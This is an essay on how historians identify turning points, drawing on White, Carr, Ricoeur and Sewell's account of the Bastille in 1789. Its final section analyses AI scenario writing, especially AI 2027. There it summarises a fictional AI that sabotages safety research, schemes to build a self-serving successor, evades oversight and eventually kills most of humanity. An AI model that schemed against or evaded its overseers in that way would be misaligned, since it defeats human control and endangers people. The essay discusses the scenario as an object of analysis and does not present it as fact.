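Of the four plots, satire is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the facts alone determine whether there was a turning point. A satirist could accept every date from 1789 to 1815 and still tell the Revolution as a story without one, in which France replaced a king with an emperor and then took back the old king's brother.

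White wrote that the best grounds for choosing one perspective on history over another are "ultimately aesthetical or moral rather than epistemological", so he didn't think evidence settles the choice between plots. Levisohn (2002), in *Stories about Stories about History*, quotes this line and reads White as holding that statements about single events are true or false in the ordinary way, but that the choice of a whole narrative depends only on the historian's taste and politics.

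### Michelet's Revolution and Tocqueville's

In "The Historical Text as Literary Artifact", White compares two French historians who wrote about the Revolution within a few years of each other. He says Jules Michelet made it a drama of romantic transcendence and Alexis de Tocqueville made it an ironic tragedy. According to White, the two men had different ideas about which kind of story fitted the facts they knew, though neither knew more of the facts than the other.

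The hero of Michelet's *History of the French Revolution* (1847–1853) is the French people. He wrote that the attack on the Bastille was an act of faith and not at all reasonable. The high point comes exactly a year later, at the Festival of Federation on 14 July 1790, when national guards from all over France gathered on the Champ de Mars in Paris to swear loyalty to the nation. For Michelet, the barriers between provinces and classes fell away that summer, and France became one people. He treats much of what came later, including the Terror, as a loss of that unity. If his romance has a decisive moment, it is when the people act together and discover that they are a nation.

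Tocqueville's *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) stops as the Revolution begins, so the Bastille hardly matters in it. He planned a sequel but died before finishing it. Tocqueville argued that the kings had already gathered power into the hands of royal officials, and that the revolutionaries completed this work while thinking they were undoing it. He put the decisive moment in the later Middle Ages, when a nation tired of disorder let its kings impose a general tax without its consent. The nobles agreed to this as long as they didn't have to pay. He wrote that almost all the vices that eventually killed the old regime grew from that day. This has the form of a tragic error, because by protecting their own interests the nobles prepared their own destruction more than three centuries later.

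Michelet and Tocqueville knew the same later events but traced them to origins in different centuries. White's theory partly explains why, since each historian needed a turning point that suited his plot. Michelet needed a victory, and a tax exemption could not serve as one. The exemption suited Tocqueville better than a festival would have, because he needed a mistake whose consequences nobody saw for a long time.

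But the two men were also asking different questions. Michelet asked when the French became a nation, and Tocqueville asked how the French state became so centralised. Michelet could answer with 1790 and Tocqueville with a medieval tax without contradicting each other. Tocqueville's plot also depended on evidence more than White's account suggests. He spent months reading the records of royal administrators, especially at Tours, to find out how much they controlled before 1789. If he had found towns and parishes running their own affairs, he could not have said that the Revolution continued the work of the kings, however much he preferred tragic plots.

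### Endings and moral judgement

The *Annals of Saint Gall*, from a Swiss monastery, list the years of the early eighth century. Some years have a short note, such as a hard winter or a good harvest, and others are blank. For 732 the annalist notes that Charles fought the Saracens at Poitiers on a Saturday, but doesn't say who won or give the battle any more emphasis than the weather. Later historians made it one of the most famous turning points in European history because they thought Charles Martel's victory had stopped the Muslim conquest of western Europe.

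White discusses these annals in "The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality". They have no central subject, such as a kingdom or a people, whose fortunes could change, so no event in them can count for more than another. White's example of a chronicle, in his fuller sense of the word, is the *History of France* by Richer of Reims, a monk of the late tenth century. Richer has a subject and a setting, but his work breaks off. A full historical narrative has a conclusion, from which the reader can see what the earlier events meant.

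White claims that such an ending, which the historian has to choose, is also a moral judgement. A history of the Revolution that ends in 1790 is likely to be about liberation. One that ends with Robespierre's death in July 1794 will probably be about terror, and one that ends with Napoleon's coronation in 1804 about the loss of freedom. The ending also affects which earlier moment looks decisive. Following Hegel, White connects the moral judgement with law. He argues that people write narrative history when they have a social order whose authority somebody might dispute, and they want to use events to show who was in the right.

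One of White's examples of a complete narrative is Dino Compagni's chronicle of Florence, which supports his argument but also shows the risk of letting a sense of justice decide the ending. Compagni was a merchant who had held high office in the city and had seen its factions ruin it. He ended his account in about 1312 by warning the wicked citizens that the emperor, Henry VII, was coming to punish them. This was a just ending, as White would expect, but the punishment had not happened yet. Henry failed to take Florence and died in 1313.

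White's claim fits political history better than other kinds. A historian of grain prices may stop where the records stop, with no moral in mind. Still, White is right that a historian's choice of how far to follow events can favour one side.

### Selection is not invention

The philosopher Noël Carroll directly attacked this position in his 1990 article "Interpretation, History, and Narrative". White argues that because historians select events, they impose their stories. Carroll objects that selecting events does not mean inventing the story. A doctor who explains a broken wrist will mention the ice on the step and leave out the patient's breakfast, but her account is still true.

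Carroll thinks White classed histories with fictions because he wrongly assumed that a true account of the past had to be a perfect copy of it, which no story is. A history can be incomplete and still be accurate about the events it includes and the links between them. If the news of Necker's dismissal brought crowds onto the streets, a historian who says so has not invented the connection.

Levisohn reaches a similar conclusion by denying that facts and plots are as different as White supposed. Even a man sitting on the bank would have had to see many separate movements as a single event, starting on one side of the river and ending on the other, before he could say that Caesar had crossed the Rubicon. If even simple facts like this already have something like a plot, there are no plotless facts for historians to impose one on. Levisohn adds that historians start from existing accounts rather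 than inventing their plots from nothing. Someone studying a French village in the early nineteenth century, for example, starts with accounts of the Revolution, the Church and early industry, and finds out how far they hold there.

These objections defeat White's general argument, but they leave him a smaller point that is important for turning points. Perhaps there would have been no rising without Necker's dismissal, the king would not have given way without the rising, and the king could have held Paris if he had not sent the regiments back. If so, the dismissal, the rising and the withdrawal were all necessary for what followed, and all meet the definition of a turning point. The evidence shows that each one mattered but doesn't single one out, so a historian who writes about *the* turning point of July 1789 is choosing among several real ones.

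### The Holocaust debate

White had admitted early on that a historian can "misfire" by choosing a plot that doesn't fit. He did not suppose that anyone would accept the life of President Kennedy as a comedy, though he thought romance, tragedy and satire were all possible. Levisohn argues that White never saw how much he had conceded. The assassination rules out comedy when combined with beliefs that almost everyone holds, such as that it is a misfortune to die young and by violence. Levisohn compares these beliefs to gears that connect the facts to the plot. If facts can exclude one plot in this way, then plots are not immune to facts.

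In 1990 the historian Saul Friedlander organised a conference in Los Angeles where White had to defend his view in a much harder case, the Nazi murder of the Jews. If historians supply the plots, someone might be able to write that history as a comedy, or as a romance with the killers as heroes, without making a factual mistake. The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg argued that White had no adequate answer to a Holocaust denier whose story proved politically effective. The papers appeared in 1992 as *Probing the Limits of Representation*.

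White's distinction between facts and plots let him answer Holocaust denial, because someone who says that the murders did not happen has made a false statement, whatever plot it belongs to. But he also conceded that if someone presented the Third Reich as a comedy or a pastoral, we could appeal to the facts to dismiss the account. He made an exception for writers who use an unsuitable form ironically, such as Art Spiegelman, whose comic book *Maus* tells the story of his father's survival with the Jews as mice and the Germans as cats. The concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of White's paper, where he had said that facts could limit the kinds of story we tell only if events already had the form of a story. Martin Jay, a historian who commented on the paper in the same volume, complained that White had undercut the most powerful part of his own critique.

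White also discussed a less extreme case that is more useful for understanding turning points. In a 1986 book, the German historian Andreas Hillgruber treated the German army's defence of the eastern front in the last winter of the war as a tragedy, and asked historians to identify with the soldiers and the civilians they were protecting. In that story, the Soviet offensive of January 1945 is the catastrophe. But the Germans could keep the camps behind the front running as long as it held, and the same offensive brought the Red Army to Auschwitz on 27 January.

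The facts are compatible with a tragedy about the refugees of East Prussia, many of whom suffered terribly. They count against any version in which the soldiers' resistance only saved lives, but a historian can write that version without a single false sentence by leaving out the camps. Carroll's defence of selection therefore needs a limit, because a selective account can be true and still mislead if it omits something that would change the reader's view of the events that remain. The debate seems to have reduced White's original claim to a weaker one, that facts exclude some plots but usually leave several others possible.

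### Whether anyone can assess the choice

In *Knowledge and Narrative*, Van den Akker denies that the choice is a matter of taste when several plots survive. He argues that every historical narrative has a thesis, a central message that the historian uses to redescribe everything else. In Glenda Sluga's history of diplomacy after Napoleon, the thesis is that Europeans of that period invented the modern international order. In José Carlos de la Puente Luna's book on Andean travellers to the Spanish court, the thesis is that the travellers helped build the early modern Habsburg empire.

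Mink called such conclusions "ingredient" because they can't be understood apart from the history that leads to them. A chemist can use another chemist's result without repeating the experiment, but someone who reads only the last line of Sluga's book won't know what she means by "invented". Van den Akker goes further, holding that a thesis is neither true nor false and that no evidence could confirm or refute it. For example, Puente Luna finds the beginnings of the modern era in voyages that began in the sixteenth century, while Timothy Brook, in *Vermeer's Hat*, finds the dawn of the global world in the seventeenth. Van den Akker thinks it would be silly to search the archives to find out which is right.

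He still thinks that historians can give reasons for preferring one thesis to another, and he lists three criteria:

- **Consistency.** The thesis has to hold the book together, and the historian has to be able to explain how it relates to rival accounts and improves on them.
- **Originality.** It has to show readers something that earlier historians missed or misunderstood.
- **Scope.** This is the distance between what the sentences state one by one and what the narrative reveals about the same events. It has nothing to do with how many years or countries the book covers.

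Sluga's treatment of the writer Germaine de Staël shows how this works. Historians of diplomacy had tended to treat salons run by women as the opposite of modern, professional politics. Sluga makes Staël's salon and letters of 1812 part of how the coalition against Napoleon formed, and so part of how modern diplomacy began. Sluga and her rivals agree that the salon existed but disagree about its significance. Van den Akker uses the same idea to answer Mink's puzzle about why histories do not accumulate. Historians' shared knowledge of a period grows as they publish, but their theses compete with and replace one another.

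David Weberman, who thinks that past events themselves change over time, doubts that anyone can compare narratives for accuracy without measuring them against the past. Van den Akker replies that this objection is circular because it assumes that a thesis should be judged by its correspondence to the past. But van den Akker also helps Weberman's case. He agrees that evidence could refute the claim "Reagan's foreign policy ended the Cold War," so he does not count it as a narrative thesis.

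A claim that something was a turning point looks much more like the sentence about Reagan than like the dawn of the global world, because it implies that things would have gone differently without the event. Van den Akker says that whether the salons had political influence is a question for evidence. If they had none, Sluga could hardly still call them integral to a new international order, whatever the scope of her thesis. Evidence can therefore bear on a thesis through the claims about influence that the thesis depends on. Van den Akker's criteria are more useful for choices that evidence leaves open, such as what to write a history of and which of several necessary events to put at the centre. White called those choices aesthetic or moral. Historians do give reasons for them, but van den Akker accepts that historians' questions change with the times they live in, so a later generation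 may have good reasons to put a different event at the centre.

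## The case that turning points are lived and made by participants

Danto, Mink and White all describe people who look back on events. In their examples, the participants act without knowing what they have begun, and its significance becomes clear only later. Their critics object that participants act with an ending in mind, and that they sometimes work out among themselves, within days, what an event will mean. The critics also say that an event has its effects whether or not anybody describes them.

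### Action with an end in view

The American philosopher David Carr wrote "Narrative and the Real World" (1986) partly to answer Mink's claim that stories are told and not lived. Carr thinks it is a mistake to accuse stories of distorting a bare series of physical events, because histories are about human life, which nobody experiences as such a series. He uses the philosopher Edmund Husserl's example of a melody. Someone who hears the fourth note still has the first three in mind and expects the tune to continue. Otherwise she would hear four separate sounds.

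Actions have even more structure than melodies. A person doing something has already started and is working towards a finish, and Carr thinks this means-end structure is closely related to a story's beginning, middle and end. On 14 July 1789, for example, the Parisians had just taken more than thirty thousand muskets from the Invalides, a military hospital, but had very little powder. As they crossed the city to the Bastille, they were in the middle of an action, and most of them could have said how it began and how they wanted it to end.

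Carr then considers a better objection. A story also has a narrator, who knows the ending and so can leave out whatever turned out not to matter and see ironies that the characters miss. Carr replies that people do something similar when they plan. They imagine the job finished and look back at the steps it will take, which also shows them what they can ignore. He admits that this hindsight is only simulated, since planners aren't really in the future. But he thinks the historian's hindsight refines a point of view that action already includes. We sometimes change the story to fit events and sometimes act to make events fit the story. In a passage from his book *Time, Narrative, and History* that the wiki nLab reproduces, he grants Mink that narration creates meaning, but says that it does so "in the course of life itself".

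This also applies to groups, which matters because few individuals can change the direction of a country. Carr says a group becomes a community when its members accept a story about what "we" have suffered and are trying to do. A leader or a journalist may tell the story for the other members, who are both its audience and its characters.

Alasdair MacIntyre reached a similar view in *After Virtue* (1981), where he wrote that "Stories are lived before they are told" (quoted in *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding*, 2020). He imagines a stranger at a bus stop who suddenly tells him the Latin name of the common wild duck. The sentence is clear, but we don't know what the man is doing until we learn, for instance, that he has mistaken MacIntyre for someone who asked him about ducks yesterday. If we need a story to understand what someone is doing, the story can't be something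 that historians add afterwards. In *"Life as Narrative" Revisited*, Hyvärinen (2008) similarly criticizes Mink and White for seeming to assume that people first have a raw experience and only later interpret it. He thinks this may be true of the distant past but doubts that it is true of individual lives.

According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, MacIntyre conceded to Mink that we can call battles decisive, or hopes unfulfilled, only in retrospect. A turning point is a decisive event, so MacIntyre's argument shows that people live through beginnings, middles and ends, but not that they live through turning points as such.

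Some philosophers doubt even the first part. Freeman (2015), in *Narrative as a Mode of Understanding*, discusses Galen Strawson, who says that he has no sense of his life as a narrative and that many people are like him. This barely weakens Carr's view, since a man who never thinks of his life as a story can still go to the Bastille for gunpowder. Freeman defends narrative against Strawson, but he also holds that narratives always look back from some present moment, which is closer to Danto's view than to Carr's.

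Defenders of the hindsight view have a good answer to Carr, because the endings people expect often don't happen. When Louis XVI dismissed Necker and surrounded Paris with troops, he seemed ready to dissolve the National Assembly and rule by decree. If that was his plan, he already had a story in mind and had picked its decisive moment. He may even have picked the right moment, but the outcome went against him. The Parisians got the ending they wanted when they captured the gunpowder, yet hardly anyone now thinks the day was important for that reason. So a plan can succeed and still leave out what made the event a turning point.

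Carr replies that we are usually fairly successful at dealing with the future, since we do manage to act. This is true of building a house, one of his own examples of shared action, but less true of an uprising, in which several groups are trying to make incompatible stories come true. Carr has shown that people can aim at a turning point and can experience a day as decisive while it is happening, but not that they are right about it.

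### Ricoeur's three stages

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur took a middle position in *Time and Narrative* (first volume 1983). He divided the relation between life and stories into three stages, which he called mimesis₁, mimesis₂ and mimesis₃, after the Greek word for imitation.

In the first stage, people understand action before anyone tells a story about it. They know what goals, motives and allies are, and they can interpret what others do. A raised arm may be a greeting, a vote or an attempt to stop a taxi, and they can usually tell which from the setting. Ricoeur, quoted by Freeman, described life at this stage as "a story in its nascent state".

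The second stage is the plot, in which someone makes a whole out of a mixture of people, aims, accidents and unexpected results. In Ricoeur's view, beginnings, middles and ends come from this stage, so he agrees with Mink that they are not features of action itself. Histories and novels both have plots in this sense. Ricoeur says in *Time and Narrative, Volume 2* that they are separated by a claim to truth, which belongs to the third stage.

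In that third stage, readers return to the world of action with the plot in mind and may act differently because of it. Hyvärinen notes that the psychologist Jerome Bruner took up Ricoeur's idea that narrative and life imitate each other.

Suppose a crowd storms a fortress to defend its city, and everyone there understands the attack that way. A journalist then writes that the people have risen and overthrown a tyrant. Readers in another town, who had never thought of a riot in those terms, decide to overthrow their own ruler. The turning point first appears in the journalist's plot, but that plot helps cause the readers' decision, so a later historian will have to include it among the events.

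Carr thought that Ricoeur had conceded too much. If a plot gives events a form they did not have, it describes them as if they were something else, which is nearly what White said. Gubman (2018), in *A.C. Danto and P. Ricœur*, finds Ricoeur close to Danto as well. Ricoeur accepted much of Danto's account of narrative sentences and complained mainly that Danto had neglected plot. So people who think that turning points need hindsight can accept most of Ricoeur's scheme. The third stage causes them trouble because it allows a plot to change events long before any historian describes them, as in July 1789, when all three stages took less than a fortnight.

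### How the Assembly interpreted the Bastille

In *Historical events as transformations of structures* (1996, later expanded into a chapter of *Logics of History*), the historian William Sewell asked why people called a whole week of upheaval "the taking of the Bastille". He relies on the account of the historian Jacques Godechot, who thought that the capture of the Invalides, earlier on the day the Bastille fell, was the decisive military action because it showed the king that his troops would not resist the Parisians.

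Sewell defines a historical event as a branching series of occurrences that contemporaries recognise as notable and that lastingly transforms structures. By structures he means the ideas, resources and forms of power that normally keep social life running as before. Small breaks in routine happen every day, and people usually repair them. If two men fight in a bar, the bouncer throws one of them out. But if one man is white and the other black, the fight could grow into a brawl, then a police assault and a riot, and might permanently change race relations in the city. Sewell says historians call such events turning points because the events change the structures that govern what people do.

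According to Sewell, the idea of revolution changed in July 1789. Until then the word had meant any great change in the affairs of a state, and it could have described the king's move against the Assembly as well as the Parisians' resistance. Nobody used it to mean a violent rising in which the people rightfully impose a new political system. The deputies at Versailles had claimed since June to speak for the sovereign nation, but they thought of the nation's will as calm and reasonable, and of crowd violence as something like a natural disaster.

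The news from Paris reached the deputies on the evening of 14 July. The minutes describe it as disastrous and record that all discussion stopped. On the morning of the 15th, the marquis de Sillery spoke of massacres and bloody executions, and warned that the people's fury would be very hard to stop. He suspected the king's new ministers of provoking the violence as an excuse for repression. Most of the Assembly seems to have feared that the king would end up stronger.

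That afternoon a delegation of deputies went to Paris and found cheering crowds, many of them in tears, who wanted to shake their hands. By the 16th the king had also ordered his troops away from the capital. One of the delegates, Jean-Joseph Mounier, reported to the Assembly that morning in very different language. He called the massacres "troubles" and said Paris had earned its liberty by its courage. He admitted to some satisfaction at the destruction of the prison, and looked forward to a statue of a good king on its ruins. Later that day, the last nobles still refusing to take part in the Assembly's debates agreed to join.

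On the 17th the king came to Paris. The new mayor, Jean-Sylvain Bailly, handed him the keys of the city. Bailly said that Parisians had once presented the same keys to Henry IV, who had reconquered his people, and that now the people had reconquered their king.

The Assembly didn't explain why the violence of the 14th was rightful until food riots forced it to. People in Poissy and Saint-Germain-en-Laye had killed a miller they accused of hoarding grain, and a party of deputies had barely saved another man from hanging. On 20 July the conservative deputy Lally-Tollendal proposed a motion against political violence. Other deputies took this as an attack on the men who had stormed the Bastille, so they had to say how those men differed from food rioters. Robespierre asked whether anything was more legitimate than rising against a plot to destroy the nation. A little-known deputy from Brittany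 contrasted riots with "legitimate and necessary revolutions". François Buzot said that the Parisians had won the Assembly its liberty, and that citizens might have to take up arms again if despotism returned.

On 23 July the deputies discussed the killing of two officials, Foullon and Bertier, by a Paris crowd that had paraded their heads on pikes. (Sewell also dates the killings to the 23rd, although histories usually give the 22nd.) The crowd that attacked the Bastille on 14 July had killed its governor in much the same way. On 16 and 20 July, the deputies who defended that attack had not mentioned his death. Now deputies who wanted to condemn the killing of Foullon and Bertier felt obliged to defend the killings of 14 July. One said that the governor had got what he deserved. Even Pierre-Victor Malouet, a conservative, told the Assembly that a national insurrection against despotism had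 "a character superior to the power of the laws".

Sewell argues that these speeches were part of the event rather than a later interpretation of a physical assault. The attackers already saw the fortress as an obstacle to their political hopes. Their victory changed who held the guns, but it could not by itself create the idea that a crowd's violence might express the nation's will. People created that idea by speaking and acting on it, and it became official when the Assembly adopted it. That is why the Bastille matters more than the Invalides in his account. It already had a reputation as a place where the state buried innocent men alive, and nearly a hundred attackers died there, whereas the Invalides had fallen without a serious fight. The phrase *le peuple* also helped connect the crowd with the nation, since it could mean either the common people, who rioted, or the whole nation, which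 was sovereign.

In a postscript, Sewell considers whether the deputies were simply acting out of self-interest. He thinks self-interest explains why they sided with Paris once the king looked weak, but not why they did so by invoking a doctrine that any later crowd could use against them. That happened to Buzot in June 1793, when armed Parisians surrounded the Convention, the parliament of the time, and forced it to order the arrest of a group of deputies that included him.

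The Bastille is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that historians supply turning points. It was already famous by the end of July 1789, and its fame affected what people did next. Darnton remarked in *The Revolutionary Character of the French Revolution* that the celebrations of 1989 had little to do with what happened two centuries earlier, but participants had already given the week its plot, which was roughly what White would call a romance. A historian who left out that plot would omit one of the causes of what followed.

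Defenders of hindsight can reply that the deputies used it too. On the night of the 14th they had the same news of the assault as on the 16th, and they thought it was a disaster. They changed their minds after they saw the king retreat. Sewell himself says that if the troops had stayed and the king had won, there would have been no new idea of revolution, even if the attackers had consciously believed they were acting for the nation. The deputies therefore recognised a turning point quickly, but with two to nine days of hindsight.

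Whether their interpretation lasted also depended on later events. If the king had returned with loyal regiments in August and dissolved the Assembly, we would now read the speeches of 20 July as the opinions of a defeated party. Mounier expected the troubles to end and a good king to preside over the new constitution. That October, another crowd marched on Versailles and brought the royal family back to Paris, and Mounier left the Assembly in disgust. He was right that a new era had begun but badly wrong about what it would be like.

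Sewell accepts much of this. His definition requires a *lasting* change, and he says that analysts have to set the limits of an event "post hoc", more tentatively if its consequences are recent. But the Assembly's action in July made the storming of the Bastille an officially rightful act immediately, without any historian's judgement, just as a jury's verdict takes effect on the day even though an appeal court may later overturn it. People at the time still had to wait to find out whether that would matter a year later.

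### Effects without a storyteller

The causal reply to the hindsight view is that if an outcome depended on an event, it did so whether or not anybody tells the story. This reply does not rely on plans or speeches.

One of Sewell's examples shows that a turning point can go almost unnoticed. After the crowd had killed the governor, it called for the deaths of the soldiers who had defended the Bastille. The French Guards, royal troops who had joined the attackers, asked the crowd to spare the soldiers, and it agreed. Sewell thinks that if there had been a general slaughter, the Assembly might never have approved of the attack, and the modern idea of revolution might never have appeared. If he is right, that short exchange in front of the city hall was a turning point, though the crowd can't have known it and the pardon has no place in the usual story of the day. It still affected people who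 lived under later revolutionary governments. The example counts against Mink's view that only retrospective stories make events decisive, and against the view that participants must recognise a turning point in order to make one.

The reply needs a qualification, because some outcomes depend on what people say at the time. Godechot's point about the Invalides suggests that the king might have withdrawn his troops even if the Bastille had held out, since he already had reason to doubt their loyalty. In that case, the military outcome depended mainly on the Invalides. The new idea of revolution depended on the Bastille, and on what orators, journalists and deputies said about it. So there may have been two turning points that day, one military and one in how people understood revolution. Only the second depended on a story, and it was the story told at the time, not one that historians told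 later.

The best defence of hindsight is that an event has countless effects, and somebody has to choose among them. Gubman stresses Danto's point that anyone describing the past has to select, because nobody could list everything that happened. The storming of the Bastille gave Paris a stronger militia and helped to set off a panic in the countryside, which led the Assembly to abolish feudal privileges on the night of 4 August. It also left some families without a father, and for them 14 July was a turning point that few histories mention. Sewell gives the similar example of a divorce, which may transform one family without changing the institution of marriage.

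Large causes raise the same difficulty. *Are there historical structures?* (2007), another post on the blog *Understanding Society*, points out that we talk about the French Revolution as one thing with its own causes and effects, although it consists of a huge number of separate events and actions. We have to decide what it includes before we can ask what depended on it. Sewell dates his own event from 12 to 23 July because he is interested in the idea of revolution, and he says that a historian studying the militia might well choose other dates.

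This answer works against people who think the facts alone determine *the* turning point of 1789. It is much weaker against the causal reply, which requires only that some things depended on the storming and others did not. A historian can choose to write about the militia, but she can't decide that the king's retreat had nothing to do with the storming. Sewell adds that surprising consequences of an event may still emerge, so an event that seems minor today may turn out to have been a turning point.

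So the hindsight view is right about what the deputies knew, since nobody at Versailles on 20 July could have been sure that their new idea would last beyond the summer. But it is wrong if it means that participants only supply the events and others later give them a direction. The deputies deliberately gave these events a direction, and it lasted, although Mounier and Buzot both came to regret where it led.

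## The case for writing AI futures as histories

David Carr held that people who plan something imagine it finished and look back over the steps. Scenario writers do the same for events that no single person controls. They argue that writing a story makes a forecaster work out how each event would lead to the next, which giving only a date or probability doesn't. The writer also has to choose where in the story the decisive moments come. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, has contributed to several detailed stories about advanced AI, and the decisive moment comes at a different point in each.

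### Historians and planners

Historians usually avoid the future because nobody can predict it. The historian David Staley replied in *A History of the Future* (2002) that many futurists no longer try to. Instead they write scenarios, which are stories about one of several things that might happen. Scenario writers expect surprises and departures from the trend, as historians do, so Staley thought that most trained historians could write rigorous "histories of the future" with little adjustment. In *History and Future*, he urged futurists to view the future as a historian views the past, instead of looking for certainties as a scientist might.

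The comparison leaves out the historian's main advantage, hindsight. A historian can say that the Thirty Years' War began in 1618 because she knows the fighting lasted until 1648. A scenario writer has to invent the later events before she can say what an earlier one began. Staley's kind of scenario partly avoids this problem. In an article on teaching students about the future, Staley and a co-author describe scenarios as stories about plausible states of a future system. A writer can describe a state, such as a country where robots do most of the work, without including a decisive event. AI 2027 is a sequence of dated events, so it is closer to ordinary narrative history and needs hindsight more.

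*Scenarios and counterfactuals as modal narratives* (Booth, Rowlinson and colleagues, 2009) groups scenarios with counterfactual histories. It classes both as "modal narratives", a term the same group had introduced in *Project hindsight* (Clark, Booth and colleagues, 2007) for stories that explore what is possible, necessary or contingent. The main difference is that a scenario is about the future rather than the past. The pairing is useful for thinking about turning points, because calling an event a turning point implies a second story in which things went differently. Historians usually leave that second story untold, whereas a scenario with two endings includes both.

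Corporate planners have been more open than historians about choosing a plot. Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1980s, listed several stock plots in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), and he and the philosopher Jay Ogilvy later gave similar advice in a guide to plotting scenarios. In "winners and losers", rivals compete for something scarce. In "challenge and response", people face a series of tests, each of which changes them. "Evolution" is slow change in one direction, which people easily overlook, and "revolution" is a sudden break. Planners who choose among these plots are deliberately doing what White called emplotment. By picking "revolution" or "evolution", they largely decide whether there will be a turning point before working out what it would be.

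### Kokotajlo's reasons for concrete stories

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, is a former governance researcher at OpenAI. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), he traces his method to a workshop at AI Impacts, a small forecasting think tank. Many other participants wrote something like short fiction, such as a day in somebody's life in 2035, while Kokotajlo wrote a dated timeline that began in the present. It grew into his blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), which took him about two months of half-time work.

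He writes this way mainly because it helps him discover things. When he went through the 2020s year by year, he had to ask what people would say to chatbots once everyone had one. He realised that they would ask about the chatbots' feelings, that companies might respond by training the chatbots to be dull, and that customers would then complain. In a later, unpublished scenario, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would have a selfish reason to demand safety rules. That idea carried over into AI 2027, where the trailing American companies call for immediate regulation in July 2027 but are too late.

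His favourite example comes from a war game, an exercise in which people play the governments and companies involved. The players asked their very capable AIs to build lie detectors that worked on humans. Each side in a treaty could then ask the other's leaders every day whether they were cheating, which made treaties much easier to trust. The president also used the detectors to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team had not been thinking about lie detectors.

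The example supports his claim that writing concrete stories helps people find possibilities, but finding a possibility doesn't show how likely it is or how much space a scenario should give it. In AI 2027, lie detectors for humans appear only in a footnote and an appendix, which says that politicians would not want them. If the team had given lie detectors the same role they had in the war game, the decisive moment might have been the day the president first tested his cabinet.

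Kokotajlo gives two further reasons for writing scenarios. A public scenario spreads what people in the field already think to readers who don't know those people. It also lets readers hold its writer to account, whereas nobody can show that an expert was wrong if the expert never wrote anything down. He distinguishes scenarios from most fiction, which he considers dangerous to learn from because its writers are trying to entertain or prove a point rather than represent reality correctly.

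He says the probability that events will happen exactly as AI 2027 describes is extremely small. He would like many authors to write scenarios that branch off one another, so that readers see a tree of possibilities. His team held a contest to encourage this, but it drew only about fifteen entries, and he thought most of them were poor.

### AI 2027 month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal the second system, Agent-2, in February 2027. By March the company has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. By September it has Agent-4, which is also better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it, and it plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4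 instead of the developers.

The story has five chapters covering mid-2025 to the end of 2026, and then one for each month up to October 2027, when it splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the monthly chapters stop in December 2027, and 2028, 2029 and 2030 get one chapter each. In the "slowdown" ending, the monthly chapters continue until November 2028.

The chapters seem to be paced by human decisions, covering a month each while people can still affect the outcome and a year each once they can't. Faster events would explain the earlier change from seasons to months, but not what happens after the split. In the race ending, AIs think so fast that by mid-2028 they have lived through the equivalent of a century in six months, yet the whole year gets a single chapter.

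AI 2027 is told mostly in the present tense. In an older kind of imaginary history, which Martín Rodríguez (2022) traces to the nineteenth century, a historian living in the future uses ordinary hindsight to tell contemporaries about their past, which is our future. The narrator of AI 2027 mostly reports things as they happen, including things no observer could see, such as the president's worry about betrayal, what Chinese leaders are asking themselves, and what Agent-4 intends for its successor. This narrator resembles Danto's Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything at the moment it happens, even in other minds.

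Unlike the Chronicler, this narrator sometimes looks ahead. When China's AI companies begin to share their research in mid-2026, the narrator immediately adds that the sharing will grow over the next year until the best researchers have merged into one group. The clearest narrative sentence comes at the end of 2027 in the race ending. After describing a prosperous and optimistic holiday season, the narrator remarks that people probably never again had a realistic chance of controlling their own future, which nobody celebrating that December could have known.

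The authors write "probably", even though they decide what happens next, because they are making a judgement about a path the story doesn't take. Their account of what does happen in 2028 doesn't settle whether people could still have regained control that January. Scenario writers can stipulate what would have happened otherwise, as these authors do for October by adding a second ending, but they wrote no second ending for December.

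### Six votes to four

The events leading to the split begin in September, when Agent-3 tests Agent-4. Agent-4 does better at certain safety research tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to it, almost as if it had been working out how to sabotage the tasks. Other tests suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. The safety team writes a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

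| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **The vote** | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| **The next system** | Agent-5, which Agent-4 secretly designs to protect itself | Safer-1, which is less capable but reasons in English that people can read |
| **The economy in 2028** | AIs manage the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced | The same |
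| **The treaty with China** | Each side replaces its AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which really serves the AIs | Each side replaces its AIs with Consensus-1, which also enforces a secret bargain that favours the Americans |
| **2030** | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | China's government falls in a bloodless coup, and people begin to settle the solar system |

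The vote is 6–4 in both endings, so the outcome depends on two members. The scenario explains the decision to slow down by public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment, but the public and the fears are the same in the race ending, so nothing that happens before the vote determines its result.

If a turning point is a change to a lasting new direction, only the vote in the slowdown ending qualifies. OpenBrain was racing before October, and in the race ending it keeps racing. The vote in that ending is a missed turning point, like the revolutions of 1848, when, as the historian A. J. P. Taylor said, German history reached its turning point and failed to turn. If the race ending has a turning point, it is the loss of control around December, when Agent-5 gradually becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials, without any single event marking the change.

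The story could also have split in November, when the Chinese leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, most of the American public wants to negotiate, and the president refuses because America is winning. The Oversight Committee also thinks November is decisive, but for beating China, so it gives Agent-5 more freedom. Its members recognize an important moment but misunderstand it, as Louis XVI did when he dismissed Necker.

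For the vote to slow down to save anyone, OpenBrain still has to catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, take over most of its rivals' computing power and find a training method that gives its AIs the right goals. The authors say that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and needs luck. They admit in a footnote that Agent-4's scheming could very plausibly have gone unnoticed, in which case there would have been no memo, no committee and no vote. So the October decision is decisive only if several uncertain things happen before and after it. The decision suits a story because a small group of people face a clear choice after hearing both sides. The authors may have considered such a scene likely, but judging by their footnote, they could also have written a plausible scenario without one.

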